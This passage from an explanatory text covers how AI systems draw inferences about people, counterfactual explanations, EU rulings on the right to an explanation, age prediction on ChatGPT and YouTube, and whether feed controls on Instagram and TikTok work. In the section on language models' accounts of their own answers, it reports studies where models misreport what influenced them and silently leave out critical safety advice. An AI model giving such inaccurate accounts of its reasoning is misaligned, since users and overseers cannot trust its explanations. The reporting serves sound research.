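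For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes to each input k after dividing them by how much that input typically varies between people:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of people's values from the middle value. Explanations found with this formula tend to change only a few inputs, which keeps them short.

The nurse's score has to fall below 1. Lowering a from 0.4 to 0.25 brings it to 2 × 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.9, and lowering b from 0.4 to 0.1 also gives 0.9. The site can therefore truthfully tell her either that she watches too many gaming videos or that she watches too much on weekday afternoons.

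The site's choice of d determines which of these changes is smaller, and therefore which explanation she gets. To reach the threshold of 1, a has to fall by 0.1 or b by 0.2, so the gaming change is smaller if the site compares the raw numbers. But if the site divides each change by how much that number typically varies between users, say 0.05 for a and 0.2 for b, the results are 2 for gaming and 1 for afternoon viewing, so the afternoon change is smaller. If the site uses ordinary straight-line distance, the smallest change lowers both, to a = 0.32 and b = 0.36.

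The choice of distance had a large effect in one of the paper's examples, a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade average and entrance exam score. For one student with a slightly above-average prediction, the program looked for the change that would make the prediction average. The scaled distance changed the exam score from 39 to 34, while an unscaled distance changed the grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and left the exam score almost unchanged. For another student, the unscaled distance produced an impossible grade average of 8.4.

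The example also shows how a counterfactual can expose discrimination. The black students' counterfactuals changed their race to white, showing that the network's predictions for them depended on race. But none of the white students' counterfactuals changed their race, although the same network had scored them. So a person whose counterfactual leaves out race, age or health can't conclude that the system ignored it. Wachter and colleagues think statistics on many people reveal systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions do.

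Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, and the site should show the nurse both of hers. But neither would establish whether she is a minor, because a 15-year-old with the same viewing habits would receive the same explanations.

### How many Likes an inference rests on

A counterfactual can also explain the inference itself. Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, asked which Facebook Likes people would have to hide to stop a model from inferring something about them. They had data from 164,883 Americans who had shared their profiles and survey answers through a Facebook app. They built models that used Likes to predict 23 traits, including religion, sexual orientation and drug use, and assumed that a company would target the 10% of people with the highest scores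 for a trait. They then removed each targeted person's Likes one at a time, starting with the most influential, until the person's score fell below the cut-off.

Undoing an inference took between seven and eight Likes on average, or 2% to 3% of the total. Wrong inferences were easier to undo than correct ones for 20 of the 23 traits, with averages of 5.6 Likes for wrong inferences and 9.9 for correct ones. The difference was largest for being Muslim, where undoing a wrong inference took 2.9 Likes and undoing a correct one took 27.8. A user who learns that an inference depends on three Likes therefore has some reason to think it is weak, although correct inferences about some other traits rested on only five or six.

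The number also depends on the company's choice of model. When the researchers switched to naive Bayes, a simple method that treats every Like as independent evidence, the average rose to about 51 Likes. If someone likes five pages about the same band, the model counts them as five separate pieces of evidence. The predictions were only slightly less accurate, so a company could deliberately choose such a model to make its inferences hard to undo.

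In a longer version of the study, Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2015) propose a "cloaking device" that would hide a Like from the model while the user's friends could still see it. This looks practical because users would need to hide only a few Likes. But the study counted it as a success as soon as a user fell outside the top 10% and was no longer a target, even though the model might still assign the trait a fairly high probability. The researchers also built their own models, so the numbers may not hold for Facebook's.

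### The right to an explanation in EU law

The European Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the GDPR contains a legally binding right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues had written in 2017 that it did not.

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she could not afford it. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her anything more because of a trade secret.

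An Austrian federal court found in 2019 that the company had not told CK enough for her to understand how it had reached the score. The company had explained the score by saying that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". CK won, but the company provided nothing further, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the decision. She then took the city to court.

The Viennese court appointed an expert, who said CK should receive the formula, the personal data used to calculate her score, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that led to the same value. The expert said she should also see scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's explanation.

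CK had good reason to check the information she had received. It showed very good credit, including a score, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. She could notice the contradiction only because she knew about the refusal. The Viennese court pointed out that the right to information would be useless if companies could supply false information, and it asked the European Court of Justice what the law required.

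The European court ruled on 27 February 2025 that a person in CK's position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The company cannot satisfy this duty by providing a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. Having a complicated system does not excuse it from explaining. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one it disclosed to CK, the company must explain the difference.

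The court also said the Viennese court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This is essentially the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

The court rejected the Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. The expert wanted CK to have other customers' scores, which would have to go through this process.

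CK can understand a short counterfactual but cannot tell whether it is true. The formula and a year of scores would make a check possible, but few customers could perform it. Under this arrangement, an authority can check without publishing the formula, provided it has the staff and actually does so.

The right to an explanation applies to decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. A refused phone contract can qualify, but which flight a chatbot lists first probably doesn't. Most inferences that feeds and chatbots make therefore fall outside the right, so users have to rely on whatever explanation the company or chatbot offers.

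### Language models' accounts of their own answers

A chatbot will usually answer when a user asks why it recommended something, but its answer may be plausible without being faithful.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested this with quiz questions. They added a suggestion from the user, such as a possible answer, and told the model to end by stating what it had relied on. They then asked the same question four times without the suggestion. When the model had given the suggested answer, they classed the suggestion as influential if that answer appeared at most once in the four repeats, and as making no difference if it appeared at least three times.

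Nine of the eleven frontier models credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so its statements were almost useless for telling the two apart. GPT-5.5 did somewhat better, crediting 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of the others. Zhou and colleagues score each model by averaging its success rates on the two kinds of suggestion, so random guessing scores 0.50. No frontier model scored above 0.66.

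The researchers tried to fix this by training a model to admit such influences in its reasoning, the working it writes before its answer. The model scored 0.74 in its reasoning but 0.50 in the final answer, so a user who read only the answer gained nothing. A more direct method was to take a model's own responses, replace the closing statement with one that matched the results of the repeats, and train the model on them. This raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 0.49 to 0.86. But training on user suggestions alone made models worse at crediting other sources, such as search results, so a company can't assume that training a model to admit one kind of influence will make it admit others.

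These suggestions were visible in the conversation. An inferred trait may not be, which leaves the model less to cite in an explanation. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) comes closer to that situation by testing how a chatbot's own notes about a user affect later advice. In an unrelated first chat, the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The models nearly always saved this as a general trait. GPT-6 Luna, for example, noted that the user "gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult".

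With the note in memory, the models answered everyday questions about money, health, law and safety. Each question had a few critical points that a good answer should include, such as the risk of carbon monoxide for someone setting up a generator near an attached garage. In four of the five models, the share of answers that missed a critical point was 5 to 14 percentage points higher than with a neutral memory. Between 75% and 94% of these omissions came with no sign that anything was missing.

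Part of the increase came from having had an earlier chat at all. When Cahyono compared the results with those from the same chat without the remark about anxiety, only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a clear effect (8 points). So the study is better evidence that models leave things out without saying so than that the inferred trait causes the omissions.

In a harder version, the memory described an anxious user who liked brief answers, and the user also asked the model to keep it simple. Instructing the model to say when it had left out details reduced silent omissions to 2–8% of answers. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite still missed a critical point 58% of the time, down from 68%. A user who reads that the answer omits details knows to ask for more, but she still doesn't know that the model considers her anxious.

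Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, examined stated reasons on a larger scale, but varied the traits of the doctors being recommended rather than those of the user. Seven models, most of them small, chose among five invented doctors and gave a reason each time. A woman's name raised a doctor's chance of being chosen by 2.5 percentage points, and names that suggested a Hispanic, South Asian or Black doctor raised it by 1.3 to 2.9 points compared with white-sounding names. The models mentioned gender or ethnicity in at most 0.03% of their reasons. An effect of 2.5 points changes few individual choices, so even perfectly faithful reasons would seldom mention gender, though they would still mention it far more often than the models did.

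Models are also poor at producing counterfactuals about themselves. According to *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), the changes models propose almost always flip their answer but are far larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most of the proposed changes no longer flipped the answer. If the video site used such a model, it might tell the nurse that her account would not have been restricted without any gaming or afternoon viewing, which is true but not very useful. If asked for the smallest change, it might suggest cutting gaming to 35%, which would leave her score at 1.1 and her account restricted.

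### Does the explanation predict what the system does?

A faithful explanation should help someone predict how the system would respond to different data. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls the test of this *counterfactual simulation*. A person or another model sees the original data, the result and the explanation, then predicts the result for altered data. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a version in which people and language models make predictions both before and after they see the explanation. The earlier predictions are needed because people can often guess what a system will do without any explanation. If, for example, they are right 70% of the time before and 78% after, the explanation improved their accuracy by 8 percentage points.

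Researchers who used this test on language models' explanations of themselves have reached conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that the explanations improved predictions for every model it evaluated, and that they contained information an outside observer could not have supplied. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from two Qwen models did not help predictors, which ranged from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Training the models to explain themselves better helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the trained models gave specific, confident explanations that were often wrong. The paper suggests that the results may conflict because the tasks were different. Anyone building a check therefore cannot assume that explanations that score well on one task will score well on another.

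Someone who can change the data can skip the predictions and test the explanation on the system itself. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) studied answers that seemed to flatter the user's views. When the researchers reversed the preference in the user's profile, for instance from A to B, 94.8% of the answers switched sides. That is strong evidence about the cause, whatever reasons the model might have given. A researcher with access to the model's activations could also compare its explanation with a probe's output, or with the internal signal that Yan and colleagues measured.

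The Lisbon traveller can do a small version of this herself. If the assistant says it chose the 6 a.m. flight because of her tight schedule, she can ask again in a fresh chat with a looser schedule, and the flight should change. She can then restore the tight schedule and delete the note that she is a student. If the flight changes this time, the explanation left out something important.

She should repeat each version more than a few times. Suppose the assistant would offer the cheap flight half the time whether or not it had the note. In four tries without the note, there is a 31% chance (5 in 16) that it would offer that flight at most once, and she would wrongly conclude that the note was the cause. With ten tries, the chance of seeing the flight at most once drops to about 1%.

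Changing one input at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose a boy watches the video site only on weekday afternoons (b = 1) and spends 60% of that time on gaming (a = 0.6), so his score is 2.2. Without the gaming, his score would be 1, and without the afternoons it would be 1.2. The site would treat him as a minor either way, so a tester who removed one input at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although together they are the whole reason. Testers should also remove inputs together.

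### Does it help the person find an error?

An explanation can pass the prediction test and still be of little use to the person it is about. Suppose the nurse's nephew has been watching gaming videos on her tablet, and her own share of gaming is 0.2 rather than 0.4. Her correct score is 0.8, so the site should not have restricted her account. If the site tells her that less afternoon viewing would have cleared her, she checks her afternoons, finds the site's record of them correct, and gives up. The explanation about gaming would have led her to the mistake. A site that wants its users to find errors should list each input that could alone have cleared them, with the value it recorded.

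A company or an auditor could test which kinds of explanation help people find errors by planting known errors in some test profiles, giving groups of participants different kinds of explanation, and counting the errors each group finds. They should also count how often participants dispute correct entries, since an explanation that makes people suspicious of everything would otherwise look successful.

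The planted errors should include wrong conclusions as well as wrong data. If the nurse really spends 40% of her viewing time on gaming, every number the site holds about her is accurate, so no list of inputs will reveal the mistake. She can find it only if the site discloses that it classified her as a minor.

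## Contesting an inference

If the video site does tell the nurse that it took her for a minor, she can object to the data it used, the conclusion it drew, what it did with that conclusion, or its use of viewing habits to estimate age at all. These objections need different arguments, and winning one may leave the others unresolved.

| What she disputes | What she has to show | What changes if she wins |
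|---|---|---|
| The input data | Her nephew watched the gaming videos | The site recalculates her score, which may or may not clear her |
| The inference | She is an adult | The site treats her as an adult but keeps its rule for everyone else |
| The use | A first-aid video that the site blocked is suitable for teenagers | She can watch the video, but the site still takes her for a minor |
| The right to draw the inference | Viewing habits are an unacceptable basis for estimating age | The site stops estimating her age, or everyone's |

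### Why correcting the data may not help

If the nurse did all the viewing herself, the site has no viewing records to correct, and her score will stay at 1.2. She could lower it by watching fewer gaming videos. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) calls this *recourse*, which means changing the inputs to get a different result. But then she would be changing her habits because of a mistaken inference. In an *appeal*, she would argue that the result is wrong.

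The site's statistics may be sound too. If 90% of users with her score are minors, the site has good grounds to infer that she probably is one, but it will still be wrong about one such user in ten. If it is wrong about her, she has to give it a fact it lacks, such as her date of birth, rather than correct one it already has.

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, but it is unclear how far this helps someone contest an inference. In *Nowak*, the case about exam scripts, the European Court of Justice said that candidates could not use this right to correct wrong answers after the exam. An examiner's comments could count as inaccurate if, for instance, they failed to record what the examiner had thought of the answers. By the same reasoning, a site could argue that "estimated under 18" is accurate because its model did estimate that. The nurse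 could reply that the label describes her, not the model, and her birth date would support her, but someone labelled a "70% risk of default" has no such fact to offer.

### What a challenge needs

Besides a good argument, a person contesting an inference needs notice that it exists, standing to object, evidence, a reviewer who can change the result, and a deadline for the answer.

People can't challenge an inference they don't know about. The Lisbon traveller whose assistant took her for a student approved the flight and knew of no reason to complain. Standing is also a problem for people described in somebody else's account, such as the former partners in the ChatGPT memories that Garimella analysed. A former partner who learned of such a note might have a legal right to object, but he couldn't open the account to delete the note.

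An appeal can fail because of the reviewer even when the evidence is good. Suppose a support agent answers the nurse's appeal by running the same model on the same viewing history. The model returns 1.2 again, and the agent tells her the site has confirmed its assessment. Under EU regulators' guidance on automated decisions, a reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the decision, which this agent lacks.

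A late correction can be worthless. An applicant for a flat gains little from winning an appeal after the landlord has let it to someone else. The GDPR usually gives organisations one month to respond to a request, which they can extend by two months if the request is complex. That may be acceptable for a credit file, but it is far too slow for a flat application.

### Age estimation on ChatGPT and YouTube

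Two of the world's largest online services now do roughly what the nurse's video site does. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may consider the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they are active, how they use the account and how long it has existed. It can class someone as under 18 even if they signed up with an adult's date of birth.

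ChatGPT users whom OpenAI classes as under 18 get a version that the company's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) presents as a learning tool with stronger protections. It reduces violent and sexual content and limits some features, though the account stays active and shows no ads. OpenAI says in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that it defaults to the safer version when it is not confident about someone's age. This makes it more likely that an adult will get the teen version by mistake.

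YouTube started using a model to estimate the ages of American viewers on 13 August 2025 (Android Authority, 2025). It now also uses the model in several other countries, including Australia, Brazil and the United Kingdom. The model's signals include the types of videos someone searches for, the categories they have watched and the age of the account. Its estimate overrides the birthday on the account. If the model classes a viewer as a teenager, YouTube turns off personalised advertising and turns on its digital wellbeing tools, among other changes.

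When ChatGPT moves an adult to the teen version, she receives an email and a prompt to verify her age. She can also look up her age category in the settings. This is much better notice than people get of most inferences. To change the category, she has to go through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days of verifying her age and sends OpenAI only her date of birth or an age prediction. YouTube accepts an ID, a selfie or a credit card as proof of age.

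The selfie option can replace one inference with another, since software estimates her age from her face instead of her habits. A 19-year-old who looks young could fail both checks. An ID is more reliable but reveals more, especially if the user never put a real name on the account. Google, which owns YouTube, says it may use an uploaded ID to improve its verification services and that some IDs may be reviewed manually.

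In January, OpenAI promised that adults misjudged as teens would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. According to the November 2026 help page, however, adults whose accounts were moved from the ordinary version to the teen one can verify at any time, but others have to check whether their account offers the option. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* adds that users who reach the limit of failed attempts must contact support, and that the teen protections may stay in place after a failed check.

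A user can make this kind of appeal without knowing which signals the model used or what score it gave her, because proof of age overrides both. But a successful appeal does not reveal why the model was wrong. If it regularly mistakes night-shift workers for teenagers, each worker will have to appeal separately unless the company studies the model's errors.

Users who object to age prediction itself have fewer options. They can email their objections to OpenAI, but the surest way to stop the predictions is to verify their age, because OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once it is verified.

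### How many adults would have to appeal

OpenAI gave no error rate in its January or August announcement. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. The nurse had the opposite problem, but the two errors are connected, because a company that wants to miss fewer minors has to class more borderline users as minors, and some of those will be adults. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media for families, points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how well the system detects teenagers who gave a false age.

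The evidence about misjudged adults is mostly complaints. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version who thought the remedy invaded their privacy. Android Authority found many similar reports from YouTube users on Reddit. These reports show that the error happens but not how often, since adults the model judged correctly have no reason to post about it.

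Even a low error rate would affect many people. If a service wrongly classed 2% of 100 million adults as minors, it would misclassify 2 million people. Suppose it also had 10 million users who were minors and correctly identified 88% of them. It would then flag 10.8 million accounts, and about 19% of these would belong to adults.

Software can check most IDs and selfies, so 2 million appeals are manageable. If a human reviewer spent ten minutes on each one instead, the appeals would take 333,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 200 people. At that volume, a company that wants to offer human review of every inference would have to make far fewer errors or hire far more reviewers than most support departments have.

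Not everyone who is misjudged will appeal. Some adults have no suitable ID, some don't want to send a photo of their face to a company they have never heard of, and a few may prefer having no ads. If only 400,000 of the 2 million misjudged adults verified their age, a company that counted successful appeals would put its error rate at 0.4% instead of 2%. A better method is to test the model on volunteers whose ages are known and report the errors for adults and minors separately.

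### Traits that no document can settle

Age is unusually easy to prove. Most adults have a third-party document that states it, and age means the same thing to the user and the company. Few other traits that AI systems infer are like this.

| Inference | What could settle it | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| She is a student | A letter from the university | It goes out of date when she graduates |
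| She has a low income | Payslips or a tax return | These reveal much more than the company had inferred |
| She has an irregular heartbeat | An electrocardiogram | A normal recording does not rule out episodes at other times |
| She is a conservative | Only her own account | A demand for proof would be worse than the inference |
| She will miss loan repayments | Nothing, at the time of the decision | If the lender refuses, nobody will find out |

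Disputes over emotions belong with the last two rows. Where no document exists, a company can still accept the person's word if little depends on the inference. For decisions such as loans, the person has to challenge something other than the truth of the inference, such as the quality of the method behind it.

### What people want when they contest a decision

Yurrita and colleagues asked what people would need to challenge this harder kind of decision. They interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain, and chose them to have a range of knowledge about AI. As their case, they used a system that Amsterdam had designed to estimate how likely a home was to be an illegal holiday rental once a neighbour or a rental platform had reported it. The city had not deployed the system by January 2024.

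Each participant read an invented letter from their own city. It said the city had found their home to be an illegal rental, warned of a fine of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. They then saw an information sheet about the system that listed the features that had raised their risk score. The street code (+3.87) and whether the report was anonymous (+2.5) raised it the most.

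All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, which the list of features didn't explain. One participant asked whether the city was accusing them of breaking the law or only reporting a probability, and said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed" and "Don't give me these numbers." Nobody can rebut a street code, but an official could have given the date of an alleged rental, which a homeowner can check.

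Participants wanted to dispute different things depending on their situation. If they had rented out the home with a licence, they would produce the licence. If they had not rented it out, they would have to prove that no rental had happened, and only then did some of them start to question the system. People who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how it worked because they didn't see how they could use the information. Those with experience of AI fairness wanted to question the weights, the choice of features and how the city had developed the model.

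Participants generally preferred a human reviewer to an automated one, and many wanted that person to understand AI. Many also asked for an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, who could ask questions on their behalf and would know about similar cases. They thought individuals should resolve their own cases, but that a group would be better at challenging the system. One imagined a "small nerdy rebellion" of people who had received the letter. A group would also have better evidence, because several wrongly flagged homes on one street could reveal a fault that no single owner would notice.

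Participants broadly agreed that citizens should not be responsible for correcting the system's mistakes. A few wanted compensation for their time if the city was wrong. One suggested that officials contact the homeowner to discuss the reasons before issuing a warning and, if the system had made a mistake, prevent it from flagging the same person again. This would catch some errors before they did harm, but it would also alert people who were renting illegally.

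All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and none had received such a letter. A few said they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview, yet some objected to the system only after reading it. A city that publishes such details on a website may therefore get few objections to its model, and it should not take this as approval.

Yurrita also tested people's reactions to explanations, human oversight and appeals in a larger online study for the dissertation *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025). Explanations and appeals made the process seem fairer. Human oversight had no clear effect, although a later study in the dissertation found that human intervention helped. These studies measured how fair a process seemed, and a process can seem fair without correcting many errors.

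### Article 22 and the credit score

The three elements in that study come from Article 22 of the GDPR. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone and that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply when a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would reword the article.

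Article 22 covers decisions, so a company that only supplies an inference could argue that the article does not apply to it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, made this argument after a lender refused someone a loan because of a SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase incorrect entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weights as a trade secret and said its customers made the decisions.

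In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the European Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have to tell the applicant. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court later relied on the GDPR's rules for such decisions to recognise a right to an explanation.

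The ruling lets people challenge an inference with the company that made it, which has the data and the method. But the applicant has to show that the lender relied heavily on the score, and the lender holds the evidence. The ruling may not cover a lender that treats the score as one factor among several, and it probably doesn't cover most inferences by chatbots and feeds.

Article 22 also does not specify what the reviewer should check. If a person at the credit agency confirms that the data are correct and the software calculated the score properly, the applicant has had human intervention but still does not know whether the score was a reasonable conclusion about them.

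### Should companies have to justify inferences in advance?

Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a remedy for this in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*. They argue that EU law treats inferences as "economy class" personal data, because people's rights to see, correct, delete or object to them are much weaker than their rights over the data they supply. They trace this weakness to earlier European Court of Justice rulings, which held that data protection law controls the use of personal data but is not meant to ensure that the resulting decisions are accurate.

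Suppose a nurse applies for a loan, and the lender rejects her because it infers that she is unreliable from how often she shops online at 3 a.m. The data are correct, and her night shifts explain them, but she can't prove that she would have repaid the loan.

Wachter and Mittelstadt would require the lender to justify such an inference before using it. The duty would cover *high-risk inferences*, meaning those that damage privacy or reputation, and those that are hard to verify, such as predictions and opinions, when they feed into important decisions. The lender would have to explain:

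- why shopping times are an acceptable basis for drawing conclusions about people;
- why the conclusion is relevant and acceptable for a decision about a loan;
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The nurse could then challenge the justification, for example by pointing out that the lender never tested its method on people who work nights, for whom shopping at 3 a.m. is normal. She can argue this without proving how she would have behaved in the future, and doing so moves much of the work from her to the lender, as Yurrita and colleagues' participants wanted.

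Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that the proposal would conflict with other rights. Companies can invoke trade secrets, freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. A lender could also object that applicants would stop shopping at night once they knew it counted against them. A regulator could reduce both problems by reviewing the justification confidentially, but then the nurse would depend on the regulator to notice that nobody had tested the method on night workers.

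Even a well-justified method would be wrong about some applicants, who would need an individual appeal as well.

General-purpose AI creates a different difficulty, which the law professor Daniel Solove describes in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026). Most privacy laws assume that a company tells people what data it collects and that they then decide whether to share it. Solove's main example is the American retailer Target, which identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion and vitamins. Those customers had agreed, at most, to reveal what they bought. Many laws also give extra protection to sensitive data such as health records, and Solove argues that this distinction no longer holds if a company can infer someone's health from soap and cotton balls.

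Solove adds that people keep discovering new things that AI can infer. This is a serious problem for a duty to justify inferences in advance, because a company can't justify an inference it doesn't expect. A lender can list the inferences in its scoring model, but OpenAI could hardly list everything ChatGPT might conclude from a conversation. The duty would be more practical if it applied when a company puts an inference to a particular use. An insurer that raises prices for customers it believes to be pregnant has made a decision it can be asked to justify, however it formed that belief.

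Solove's examples also include a study that inferred drug use from Facebook Likes with 65% accuracy. Privacy law would have to deal with both the people such inferences label wrongly and those whose secrets they reveal. A correction may be enough for someone who was labelled wrongly, but someone whose secret was exposed cannot prove the inference false and may want the company never to have drawn it.

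Other critics would put less of the burden on individuals. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* responds to an article on data brokers, the companies that trade in personal data. It endorses the article's argument that rights to opt out and delete give people a task that the brokers' system makes impossible. Someone can delete a record at one broker while others still hold enough data to infer what it contained. Ogbogu wants the law to regulate a model's ability to draw sensitive inferences, partly through compulsory impact assessments.

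Rules of that kind could also block useful inferences. *How to Regulate Harmful Inferences* (Ohm, 2021), a review of work by the legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman, notes that she concedes inference can be a form of science as well as a source of harm. A hospital and an insurer might use the same model to detect early pregnancy complications from shopping data, the hospital to offer an appointment and the insurer to raise a premium. Limiting what the model can do would stop both, but requiring them to justify each use could stop the insurer without stopping the hospital.

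## Checking that a correction changes what a recommender does

Suppose a runner injures her knee and no longer wants to see running videos. The app lists "running" among her interests, so she deletes it. This is one of the easiest inferences to contest because nobody asks her for proof. But she can see only that the word is gone from the list. To find out whether the deletion worked, she has to look at what the app recommends next, and the number of running videos in her feed varies from day to day anyway.

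### How an edit can miss the ranking

A feed's main evidence about a user is what she does. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* explains how Instagram chooses its short videos, called reels. The system gathers candidates, including reels similar to ones she recently engaged with, and a lightweight model cuts them to about 100. Other models predict how she will respond to each one, such as whether she will watch less than three seconds of it. The system then scores each reel for relevance and shows the highest-scoring ones first. Most of the inputs record behaviour. For the main feed, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, one input is how much time she has spent on an author over the past 84 days.

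Meta's pages give no formulas, but a simplified feed is enough to show the problem. Suppose two numbers describe each video. A marathon video has p = (0.9, 0.1) and a baking video has p = (0.1, 0.9). The app calculates her user vector u by averaging the videos she has watched, weighted by watch time. If she spent 80% of her time on marathon videos and 20% on baking,

u = 0.8 × (0.9, 0.1) + 0.2 × (0.1, 0.9) = (0.74, 0.26).

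The app scores each new video by u · p, which gives 0.69 for a marathon video and 0.31 for a baking video, so running comes first. What happens when she deletes "running" depends on how the app uses the list:

- *Display only.* If the app writes the list from her history just to show it to her, u stays the same and so does her feed.
- *A penalty on a label.* If the app subtracts 0.5 from every video labelled "running", the marathon video drops to 0.19, below baking. But a video about what marathon runners eat, labelled "nutrition" and with p = (0.7, 0.3), still scores 0.60 and goes to the top.
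- *A new user vector.* If the app recalculates u without the running videos, u becomes (0.1, 0.9). The marathon video scores 0.18, the nutrition video 0.34 and the baking video 0.82.

A penalty leaves u unchanged, so any part of the app that uses u directly will still treat her as a runner. Even a new user vector may not last, because each running video she watches moves u back towards running.

### What Instagram offers

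Instagram launched a control called Your Algorithm for American users of Reels on 10 December 2025, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) explains that users see an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations, and can type in topics they want to see more or less of. Instagram says a change made in one place applies to all three. Social Media Today's *Instagram rolls out algorithm control option to all English speaking users* reports that, early in the rollout, Instagram also invited people to choose three top interests for 2026.

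When Instagram recommends a post because of a listed interest, it adds a label such as "From Running". The label gives users some evidence that the list affects the feed. It is less useful for checking a deletion, because a running video recommended from watch history alone may carry no label. After deleting the interest, the injured runner could still see running videos without the label.

The control also has limits that users can notice. *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) points out that people cannot use it to ask for more posts from accounts they follow. *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) says the features Instagram was testing in June still did not address some of users' biggest requests. Meta's own page about feed recommendations, updated 19 days after the June launch, does not mention Your Algorithm among the ways to customise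 the feed. It does list "Not Interested", which stops recommendations from the post's author and "will attempt to demote similar content".

Nobody outside Meta appears to have published a test of whether editing Your Algorithm changes what people see. Official audits are no substitute. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) found that auditors of Facebook and Instagram confirmed users could reach a recommender setting but overlooked how users experience such controls.

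### A controlled test of TikTok's button

TikTok's For You page relies heavily on how long people watch each video. Users who want less of something can also mark a video "Not Interested", but the button is easy to miss because they have to open the Share menu or press and hold the video to find it. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, compared this button, an explicit signal, with skipping a video, an implicit one.

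Researchers used simulated Android phones to run sock-puppet accounts, which they controlled to see how TikTok responds. To compare two behaviours fairly, they needed accounts with the same viewing history. They recorded the messages in which the app reported one account's viewing to TikTok, then sent matching messages from new accounts that had watched nothing. In a trial with cooking videos, four accounts cloned this way received about as much cooking content as the original account, and far more than accounts with no history.

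GPT-3.5 Turbo classified each video as on or off topic using its description, hashtags and similar text. Its labels matched the majority view of four human raters about 94% to 96% of the time, but it missed about a fifth of cooking videos, so the cooking figures are probably too low.

The experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic. Each run had three phases of 200 videos:

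1. *Build an interest.* An account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every on-topic video in its feed while skipping the rest.
2. *Signal disinterest.* Clones of that account either skipped all videos, or watched the on-topic ones and then marked them "Not Interested".
3. *Return to the topic.* For each kind of signal, one clone continued as before and another went back to watching on-topic videos.

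TikTok personalised the feeds quickly. In the first phase, 44.5% of videos were on topic in both the cooking feeds and the sports betting feeds, as were 38% in the fitness feeds. For accounts that skipped everything, 8.5% of videos were about cooking and 1.5% were about each of the other two topics.

Kaplan and colleagues measured the effect's size in a separate cooking experiment, with two accounts for each behaviour. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it, and 4.75% for those that used the button. The last figure was not significantly different from the share for an account with no history. The accounts that used the button had first watched each cooking video, so the button outweighed the watch time.

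The 15 main runs were less consistent:

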